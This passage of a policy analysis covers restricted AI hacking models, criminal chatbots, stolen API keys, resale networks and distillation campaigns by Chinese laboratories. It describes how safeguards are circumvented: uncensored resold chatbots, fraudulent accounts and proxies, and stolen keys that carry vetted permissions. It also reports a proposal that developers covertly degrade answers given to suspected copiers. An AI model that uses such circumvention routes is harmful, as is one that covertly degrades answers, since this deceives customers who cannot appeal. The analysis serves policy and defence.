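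Which approach is better depends partly on where the dangerous flaws are. A few programmers can repair the Linux kernel for millions of users, so giving access to a small group works well there. But only a hospital's own staff or contractors are likely to repair its badly configured network, so they need the tools. The choice also depends on whether defenders need to find more flaws or need more time to deal with the ones already found. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, giving more people access to search for flaws may only add to the backlog.

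In practice the two companies' approaches have become more alike. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Glasswing grew from about 50 members to about 200 in June, adding power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic now expects many companies that do defensive security work to qualify for its first tier. OpenAI planned in April to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and by November it claimed "thousands" of participants. But on 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had rated "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework, only to selected members of Daybreak Red. Google also gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model. The companies' disagreement may have come as much from the strength of the models they had in April as from principle.

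### What the defenders found

The published results are mostly the companies' own figures. Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico reports that software makers had released just over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7 per cent of the number of flaws. The share of flaws fixed is probably higher, because one patch can fix several flaws and a company can repair its internal software without publishing a patch. Still, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that it had not yet reduced the risk enough.

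The partners' figures came from only 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. If there were about 200 partners, those who did not answer would need to have found about four-fifths as much on average as those who did. That may be too high, because partners with impressive results had more reason to reply.

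OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* adds that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The older GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). But Irregular, an outside laboratory, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, except on long tasks with many steps.

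OpenAI's researchers did the Firefox and Linux work, so these results are better evidence of what the model can do than of the value of giving it to vetted customers. Work by some European agencies is better evidence of that value. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how two EU cyber agencies reviewed 27 software projects using models from OpenAI and others. Maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95 per cent. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes blocked attacks it had observed. This is one small case, reported by the company that supplied the models, but it comes closer to showing a reduction in harm than any count of flaws.

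### Small and foreign defenders

O’Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting favours companies that can afford expensive contracts, even though their products depend on open-source projects with little money for security. The independent maintainers of these projects then have to deal with whatever flaws other people's tools find.

Both companies have tried to address this. Anthropic lets maintainers apply for its first tier and offers open-source projects free regular scans. OpenAI has started Patch the Planet, an initiative to help maintainers find and fix flaws, and has promised $1 billion to support defenders of critical infrastructure. It also gives grants, although the first recipients named in VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* were specialist security firms, not volunteers.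 Free scans address the cost of searching for flaws, which can be large. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel. The scans are less help to a volunteer who has one evening a week to read the results. Proposed patches should save some time, but the volunteer still has to check them.

Defenders outside the United States have less secure access. OpenAI has given access to NATO and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that American government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones. But a foreign agency also depends on the American government's continued permission, as the June order against Anthropic showed. A foreign electricity company that wants Anthropic's highest tier must also accept a review involving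 the American government.

### Who controls admission, and who sees the logs

A developer that controls access to the best hacking tools has considerable power over the security industry. It can admit one testing firm and refuse its rival, and it may also compete with both. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes two new OpenAI products that test applications for weaknesses and prepare patches, services that many of the firms applying to Daybreak sell themselves. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's safety framework governs what its models can do but not who gets access to them.

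The usual reply is that several developers now run such programmes, so a firm refused by one developer can apply to another. This limits each developer's power, but it also helps malicious applicants. Published criteria and an independent appeal would protect honest firms without that drawback, because an appeal reviews the evidence instead of letting the applicant start again with another developer.

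Privacy conflicts more directly with monitoring, since a developer cannot look for misuse in records it does not have. Records of security work are also unusually sensitive, because a customer's requests may contain its source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws, which anyone who stole the logs could use to attack it. Anthropic requires members to let it retain data, but exempts some organisations that already had approval to use its models with no retention. It plans to let eligible companies keep the records on cloud systems they control. That would reduce the damage from a theft at Anthropic, but Anthropic would still need to be able to examine the records when it suspects misuse. OpenAI lets customers keep their work out of its training data, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, but this does not stop the company from monitoring them.

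### Pressure to admit more customers

Every new member brings in revenue, so critics have reason to expect the permitted group to grow whether or not that is safe. Both programmes grew within months. OpenAI widened access further by letting security companies use its models in work for their own clients. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) dates this arrangement to June. OpenAI relies on these companies to know who the clients are.

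Both companies could have expanded access without putting profit ahead of safety. They said early on that they would expand, and wider access becomes less risky as defenders fix flaws and attackers obtain similar tools elsewhere. OpenAI also tightened its account security while admitting more people. But it plans to offer GPT-6 Cyber to every approved Red customer within weeks of the model's release, and maintainers seem unlikely to repair most of the flaws it finds in that time. The companies could make their motives easier to judge by committing in advance to a condition for each expansion, such as the repair of a certain share of the serious flaws a model has found.

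## Resale, stolen access and unauthorised copying

Customers whom developers refuse can still look for sellers who do not vet buyers. These sellers offer chatbots for criminals, access to other people's accounts, and ready-made attack software written with AI. A company with enough money can also train its own model on the outputs of a model it is not allowed to buy.

### Chatbots and malware for criminals

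In mid-2023 a seller on a hacking forum began advertising WormGPT, a chatbot that would write fraudulent emails and malicious software without refusing, for €60 to €100 a month. He closed it that August after the journalist Brian Krebs published his name, but imitators kept using the WormGPT name. Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University gathered 212 criminal chatbots and similar projects for *Malla* (2024) and traced them to eight underlying models. Some of these belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, and others were open-weight, so the sellers were mostly repackaging existing models. The researchers estimated that WormGPT, the best-known product in the trade, had earned only about $28,000 in two months.

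Later sellers have also built their products on other companies' models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold under the WormGPT name and found that one ran on xAI's Grok and the other on an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, whose seller promoted it as a private, purpose-built model, relied on commercial products, including Google's own Gemini.

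Prices have fallen. In November 2025, Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found a new WormGPT on sale for $50 a month or $220 for permanent use, while a rival product was free. An ordinary chatbot subscription cost about $20 a month, so at that level of ability, developers' safeguards added only perhaps $30 a month to the price a criminal paid for a chatbot that would not refuse him.

The share of this trade that is fraud is hard to estimate, because criminals who are cheated are unlikely to report it. Trend Micro, a security company, suspected in 2023 and 2024 that some of the advertised chatbots did not exist and that others only passed requests to an ordinary chatbot. Forescout's tests suggest that the products that do exist have improved along with their underlying models.

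Some sellers use AI themselves and sell the result. In August 2025 Anthropic described a seller in Britain who had used its Claude models to write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for it and, in Anthropic's judgement, could not have written the difficult parts alone. His customers did not need a model or an account of their own. Anthropic could close his account but not recall the software he had already sold.

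### Stolen access

Companies usually pay for hosted access by usage, and their software identifies itself to the developer with a secret key. A thief who copies the key can use the model at the company's expense. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. They took AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Sysdig, a cloud security company, estimated in 2024 that a thief could run up a bill of $46,000 a day, and found sellers offering stolen access for about $30 a month.

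Many people who use stolen access have no interest in hacking. In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately exposed an access key as a test. Within two days strangers had used it to send more than 75,000 requests, almost all for sexual role-play.

Stolen access is a bigger problem for a restriction than these uses suggest, because the thief gets all the victim's permissions. If the victim belongs to one of the vetted programmes for security testers, those permissions include the restricted capability.

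### Resale in countries where developers do not sell

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese customers buy it from resellers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a resale market that serves professors, students and programmers as well as AI companies. Some intermediaries supply accounts under false or borrowed identities, others handle payment, and others forward requests so that they seem to come from a permitted country. Customers pay as much as 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price.

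Resold access to AI models costs less than official access, although Becker and colleagues' model predicts that an illicit good will cost more than a legal one. Resellers can charge less because they avoid much of the cost of supplying it. Uren reports that they collect free credits meant for new customers, divide one subscription among several people, and sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. Some also charge for a leading model and supply a cheaper one. If fakes were as common among these resellers as in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a buyer who could recognise them would still pay only about a fifth to just over half of the official price for the real model, but the resellers may sell the work he gives them.

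Banning accounts has not stopped the trade. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a large reseller lists a "ban cost" as an ordinary operating expense. Suppose a new account costs the reseller $10 and supports $200 of sales before the developer closes it. Bans then cost the reseller 5 per cent of sales. If the developer closes accounts in half the time, the figure rises to 10 per cent, which the reseller can easily pass on to customers used to paying a fraction of the official price.

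Developers also see only part of the traffic. Cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to the same models and promise their customers privacy, so a request sent through Amazon may never reach Anthropic's investigators. Routing services such as OpenRouter can hide the original customer from every supplier. A network that spreads its requests across many suppliers may look unremarkable to each of them.

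### Copying a model from its answers

A buyer who wants the capability permanently can try to copy it through distillation, which means collecting one model's answers and training another model on them. The first model can also be used to check training data or mark the second model's work. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and some let customers do so under licence. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks its terms of service, although the technique itself is legal, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out. Distillation doesn't require the original weights, so some of a model's capabilities can be copied even if its developer secures the weights perfectly.

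In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused Alibaba too, in a letter to American lawmakers, and in September it published much larger figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) breaks these down by laboratory.

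| Laboratory | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period covered | Accusation made |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not stated | February |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not stated | February |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not stated | February |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | September |
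| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June to July | September |

These figures do not show a clear trend. Alibaba's two totals overlap, and Anthropic may have improved at detecting the campaigns. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times its February total, but the requests were of a different kind. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot were passing their own customers' conversations to Claude and using the answers as training data. If so, some people who thought they were talking to Moonshot's Kimi were getting answers from Claude.

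The laboratories have said little. CNN asked the first three for comment in February, and Liu (2026) noted that DeepSeek had yet to respond publicly to similar claims by OpenAI (*Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). Alibaba did not answer a request from the state-run Global Times in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from design changes and denied that they came from distillation (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

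### How strong the evidence is

The resale market is well documented because researchers have bought from it and its shops operate openly. There is also good evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. In an investigation carried by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry.

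The claims about particular companies are harder to check. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account details and shared infrastructure, and in some cases from what other companies had seen. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and saw the operators of the MiniMax campaign redirect nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is the right kind of evidence, but outsiders cannot examine it, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. In July several AI researchers complained about the lack of evidence for American claims that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by copying, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

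Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the accusations in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name six companies, judge that the Chinese government probably knew, and call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies may have intelligence that they cannot publish, but part of their published account cannot be right. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The agencies also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By the time of the July dispute over K3, Fable had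 been available for less than four weeks in total, so it could have contributed only to the last stages of training.

### How much ability a copy acquires

Early research suggested that copying a model's answers transferred style more than ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' responses, but the models improved little on tasks those answers did not cover.

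Results were different for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek's report on R1, published in January 2025, describes training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had produced. One of these models scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 per cent. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead, it scored 47 per cent. This is strong evidence that distillation can transfer a well-defined skill to a model that is already good. But DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, whereas American developers hide most of their models' reasoning from customers.

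Nobody outside the laboratories can measure what the alleged campaigns achieved. CNAS explains that a proper test would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It instead relies partly on volume, citing an estimate that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. R1's entire set of worked examples contained an estimated 6.4 billion. CNAS claims that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third is only about 8 to 21 times larger. DeepSeek, one of the three laboratories, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, or perhaps 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 set. On the February figures, DeepSeek could have learned rather little from Claude, while MiniMax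 could have learned a great deal.

Recent delays to Chinese AI models suggest that the country's laboratories may have depended on copying. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the two measures together endangered new releases, and Zhipu's next model was already late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that measures against distillation would hold back updates to existing models first, while limits on rented chips would do more to delay new ones. But the two restrictions tightened within months of each other, so the delays don't show how much the laboratories had depended on copying.

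### What illicit buyers get

Most of the illicit trade supplies something weaker than the restricted capability. A reseller's customer gets, at best, the public version of a model, with the same filters as everyone else. In its September report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking with Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. That is encouraging, although Fable had been on sale only since June and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

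Distillation has a similar limit, because a copier cannot collect answers that the original model refuses to give. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to an older Claude model. Kimi K3's poor results in the British and American hacking tests are consistent with this limit. But a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and general programming skill, which is much easier to copy, also helps a model find software flaws. Distillation may therefore shorten the time before unrestricted models catch up, even if it never transfers the newest capability directly.

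Weaker models can still do plenty of harm. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used older Claude models to break into a software provider and take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Later the hackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Restricting the newest models would not have stopped this attack, because the hackers did not need them.

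### Action against sellers and copiers

Closing accounts is the quickest response and the easiest for copiers to get around. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators replaced banned accounts within hours. Making answers less useful to copiers may work better. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes new measures by Anthropic that make it harder to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. The American agencies go further and advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. That would hurt copiers, who might not notice that their training data was corrupted. But a developer that wrongly suspected an honest customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so, and the customer would not know to appeal.

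Developers can also sue. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a network that had resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers had used that access to make sexual images of people without their consent. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on, and members began blaming one another online. Microsoft later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case disrupted one group, but CNAS thinks it also shows the limits of enforcement, since such sellers can start again under another name in a country that does not pursue them.

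Prosecution works best when the offender is within reach. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer living in California, of stealing secrets about the computer systems on which Google trains its AI. Distillation campaigns run from China are harder to prosecute. According to Just Security, the use of false credentials may violate American laws against unauthorised access to computers, but indictments of people in China would be difficult to enforce. It is also unclear whether the answers a model gives customers can count as trade secrets.

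The remaining option is government pressure on the companies. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to share information with developers, help them agree on good practice and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. These promises were more modest than the crackdown reported in Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). Uren was unimpressed, and the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba continued for weeks afterwards.

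The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go somewhat further by making the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models and consider sanctions against them (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Another bipartisan bill would only provide guidance (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

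The government does not need a new law to blacklist a company, but as of October it had not blacklisted any over distillation. Uren cites a Reuters report that officials had prepared to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List in June, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions were "on the table". China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers would struggle to replace.

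Blacklisting might not stop the copying. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, yet Anthropic accuses it of running a distillation campaign eighteen months later. CNAS points out that the list, like other export controls, may not cover requests that an American company answers over the internet. An emergency order by the president could forbid companies from answering them, but Anthropic already refuses to serve these laboratories, and they get access by pretending to be someone else. Financial sanctions would put more pressure on a company like Alibaba, which has American investors and business in the United States, than on a reseller that can change its name.

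## How falling costs and open models weaken a restriction

Even if nobody resold or copied a restricted model, its capabilities would become cheaper for outsiders to reproduce each year, because chips improve, researchers find more efficient ways to train models, and knowledge spreads from the first developer to others. A control can therefore weaken even if the law doesn't change. Sytsma (2026) models this process for RAND, an American research organisation, in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*.

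### When demand outgrows enforcement

In Sytsma's model, an actor, which may be a state, a company or a criminal gang, tries to acquire a capability if its value to that actor exceeds the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, actors who value the capability less also try to acquire it. The authorities tolerate access by some of the actors who seek it, and their work grows with the number of others they have to stop.

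A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose five actors would pay $1 billion for a capability. Its cost falls by two-thirds every year, and each fall triples the number of willing buyers. The authorities tolerate five users and spend $1 million a year to stop each of the others.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it | Actors to stop | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
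| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $333 million | 15 | 10 | $10 million |
| 2 | $111 million | 45 | 40 | $40 million |
| 3 | $37 million | 135 | 130 | $130 million |
| 4 | $12 million | 405 | 400 | $400 million |

With a budget of $122 million, the size of BIS's enforcement budget, the authorities cope for two years and fail in the third.

Sytsma finds that a regime of this kind fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. From the structure of the model, the conditions appear to be that the cost keeps falling, that the number of actors who want the capability outgrows the number the authorities tolerate, and that stopping the others takes more work than the authorities can sustain. No government can do much about falling costs, because researchers and chip designers in many countries cause them. But a government can slow the growth in demand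 by making the capability harder to acquire, and it can tolerate more users once defences have improved.

A government can also choose enforcement methods whose costs rise more slowly than the number of actors. If software did most of the checking, so that stopping ten times as many actors cost only twice as much, enforcement in the fourth year would cost about $30 million instead of $400 million.

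The model is deliberately simple, and its most doubtful assumption is that demand grows steadily. Many more people would break into computers if it were cheap, but few would want a pathogen however cheap it was. For biological weapons, the number of actors to stop may therefore level off while it is still manageable.

### How much time a control buys

A control that makes a capability more expensive delays each buyer until falling costs have cancelled the increase. Suppose the cost falls by a factor of g each year and the control multiplies it by k. After t years the cost is k / gᵗ times what it was at the start without the control. It is back at that starting level when gᵗ = k, so the delay in years is:

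delay = ln k / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The delay is the same for a rich state and a poor gang, although the state acquires the capability earlier with or without the restriction.

| Control multiplies cost by | Delay if cost falls 3-fold a year | Delay if cost falls 6-fold a year | Delay if cost falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.2 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
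| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |

A control that raises costs a hundredfold causes only twice the delay of one that raises them tenfold. This is discouraging for governments that hope to solve the problem by tightening a single rule.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends several layers of control instead: limits on the computing power used for training, limits on what people may ask models to do, and identity checks by cloud companies. Under the formula, if a buyer has to get past two controls that each triple his costs, his costs rise ninefold and the delays add up to two years at the slowest rate in the table. If the controls cover alternative routes, he takes the cheaper one and faces only its delay.

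The formula also assumes that the burden shrinks as other costs fall. Prison sentences do not shorten as chips improve, so a penalty can still deter people after the capability has become cheap. But penalties have the same weakness that Caulkins and Reuter found in drug markets, where each seller's risk of punishment falls if the market grows faster than the police force.

### Why estimates of the rate differ

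The range from 3 to 60 comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which cites several estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of ability declines. The lowest and highest estimates measure different things. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing power needed to train language models to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of 60 measures how much less computing power later developers needed to match an earlier model's scores on tests of practical ability.

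Scher's question is more relevant to a restriction because it includes whatever helps a follower catch up, such as better training data and distillation. But his estimate covers a short period, and developers rarely publish how much computing power they used. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs. If so, costs would fall more slowly for a small group with little hardware than for a major laboratory. Developers also have to pay experienced AI researchers, who are not getting cheaper the way computing power is.

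A control may itself speed up the decline. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites a study of export rules that the US introduced for China in 2007. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and patented more in the same technologies.

Falling costs also weaken rules that set a fixed limit on computing power, such as BIS's November limit of about 758 rented H100 chips. If the computing power needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, then three years from now those chips could train in about ten weeks a model as capable as one that would take them five years today. To keep the rule equally strict, BIS would by then have to lower the limit to about 28 chips.

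Lower limits are harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments could enforce an international agreement on AI, predicts that detecting hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as limits come down, because a few chips fit in an ordinary building. New training methods that need less communication between chips also make enforcement harder, because they could let a company train one large model across many small sites. Barnett notes that leading developers and smaller groups keep publishing research on these methods.

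### How far open-weight models lag

Most buyers will never train a model, so a restriction delays them only until someone publishes one that is good enough. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months on average. AISI found that two open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on security tasks.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, seems to fit this pattern. Stout reports that even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models from the beginning of the year. But in the joint British and American test, K3 was far behind the leading American models at attacking software, so a model can have a short lag in general ability and a longer one in hacking. The test provided no evidence that K3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced more than three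 months earlier.

These lags are an uncertain guide to the future, because nobody can measure one until an open model has caught up. They also depend on the starting date. A lag measured from a closed model's public release leaves out the time when only its developer or a few partners could use it. Developers now hold back their strongest cyber models, so open models may be further behind the best models than they are behind those anyone can buy. Distillation tends to shorten the lag, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) suggests that technical defences alone are unlikely to deter it.

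A lag of four to seven months is much shorter than the two-year delay from a tenfold increase in cost when costs fall at the slowest rate. A criminal gang might be unable to afford to train its own model, but it only has to wait until one well-funded laboratory releases one openly. Controls that only make training harder for the gang therefore achieve almost nothing. Chip controls are most useful when they slow down the laboratories that publish weights, since that delays everyone who depends on those weights.

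Restrictions on hosted models can also push customers towards open ones. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users move between channels that society can monitor and channels it cannot when a policy changes their relative cost. Making the unmonitored channel more expensive may work as intended, but raising the cost of the monitored one can drive users to uncontrolled access.

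The June order against Anthropic had the second kind of drawback. Lawfare reports that the day after Anthropic disabled its models, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised that it worked across borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering advanced capability "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats both as responses to the order. The advertising plausibly was, but Zhipu could not have trained a model overnight, so the order probably affected customer interest more than whether the model was released.

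### Why nobody can recall a released model

An open model's developer can delete the weights from its own website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. Barnett puts the weights of the largest leading open models at about one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in a little over two hours, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

Sharing the weights with a small group is less final because the authorities might still find everyone who has them, but the members could not prove that they had not made further copies. Barnett argues that the same difficulty arises before any release. Developers train a large model on many chips at once and save numerous intermediate versions, so copies exist in many places from the start. If one government told another that it had deleted a dangerous model, the other could not check. Barnett concludes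 that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model is much easier than containing the model afterwards.

Containment is harder mainly because running a model takes so little hardware. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. Training needs more chips because it processes far more text. As a standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes two. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 45 million times as many operations as generating a million tokens, which is enough text for several long books.

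A user does need enough memory to hold the weights. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so eight of them, which fit in one server, can hold a one-terabyte model. Eight chips would cost roughly $240,000, at about $30,000 each. That is too much for most individuals, but they can rent such a server by the hour or run a compressed version of the model on cheaper equipment, with some loss of quality. Eight H200s are about 1 per cent of the November rental limit, so a rule designed for large customers will not cover such a rental.

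Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting the development of more powerful AI. The paper is mostly about models that could cause a catastrophe or help build other models that could, and its preferred remedy is an international limit on training. Readers can reject that remedy and still accept the technical point, which applies equally to an image generator or a hacking tool.

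### What stays scarce

Delaying access to a dangerous capability can still be worthwhile. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between restricting the newest models and restricting a fixed level of ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls steeply once somebody has reached it. A government can therefore keep most people away from the newest models for as long as those remain expensive, but it can't keep them away from a fixed level of ability for more than a few years. Toner thinks nonproliferation is the wrong approach to misuse over any period longer than a couple of years.

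The newest models matter more for some capabilities than for others. In computer security, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, so last year's model is much less useful to a criminal if a software company has searched its code with the best model and fixed what it found. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models a bank that uses such a head start to remove flaws before an attack begins. Criminals can still attack the many organisations that never install updates, but giving defenders each new model six months before attackers get it could protect the rest indefinitely.

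Defenders can't protect people from pathogens in six months the way they can patch software. A model that is good enough to help make a dangerous virus will remain good enough, however far newer models advance. A delay is still useful if governments use the time to work on vaccines or to screen the materials an attacker needs, but keeping restricted models ahead of widely available ones does not help by itself.

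Attackers also need computing power to use a model on a large scale, which gives cloud companies a chance to notice them. This limits ambitious campaigns much more than small crimes, because harder tasks need more computing power. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 for each of the easier security tasks in AISI's comparison, so a criminal could try 1,000 of them for $280. But OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel with a much stronger model, and a gang that wanted to repeat that search with an open model would probably have to rent a lot of chips or steal access to them.

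### The dispute over open models

Supporters of open-weight models say that restricting them hurts defenders more than attackers. Stout argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of phones and laptops, whereas a free model that runs on the device could detect fraudulent messages or look for signs of a break-in. For the same reason, the American defence research agency DARPA has published the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and fix software flaws automatically. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* suggests that the American military would benefit too, since it could choose among competing suppliers and run the models securely. Outside researchers can also examine an open model directly, which the developer of a closed model may not allow.

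These are good reasons to leave most open models unrestricted, but weaker reasons to publish the most dangerous ones. A model can recognise a fraudulent email without being able to write exploits for the Linux kernel. The maintainers of widely used software do need the strongest tools, and vetted access can provide these to many of them, though it leaves out some volunteers and foreign defenders.

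The economic argument is that free older models discourage investment in better ones. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. Palladium makes a similar case, noting that research and training can account for over half of a major laboratory's computing costs. A company that runs somebody else's free model avoids that expense and can charge much less.

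Stout replies that free software has not stopped investment elsewhere. Companies built large businesses on Linux by selling other things, and if customers still want the best model, a slightly worse free one poses little threat to it. He accuses Ball of claiming both that the newest models are very valuable and that free ones will destroy the reason to build them. But both claims can be true if the lead is short. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until an open model matches it. The developer needs six months to recover its investment. If an open model catches up after four months, the developer loses $1 billion, even if customers valued its model highly during that time.

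Less investment would slow the arrival of new dangerous capabilities, but it would also shift a larger share of AI use to models that nobody can monitor. It is not clear that investment is falling.

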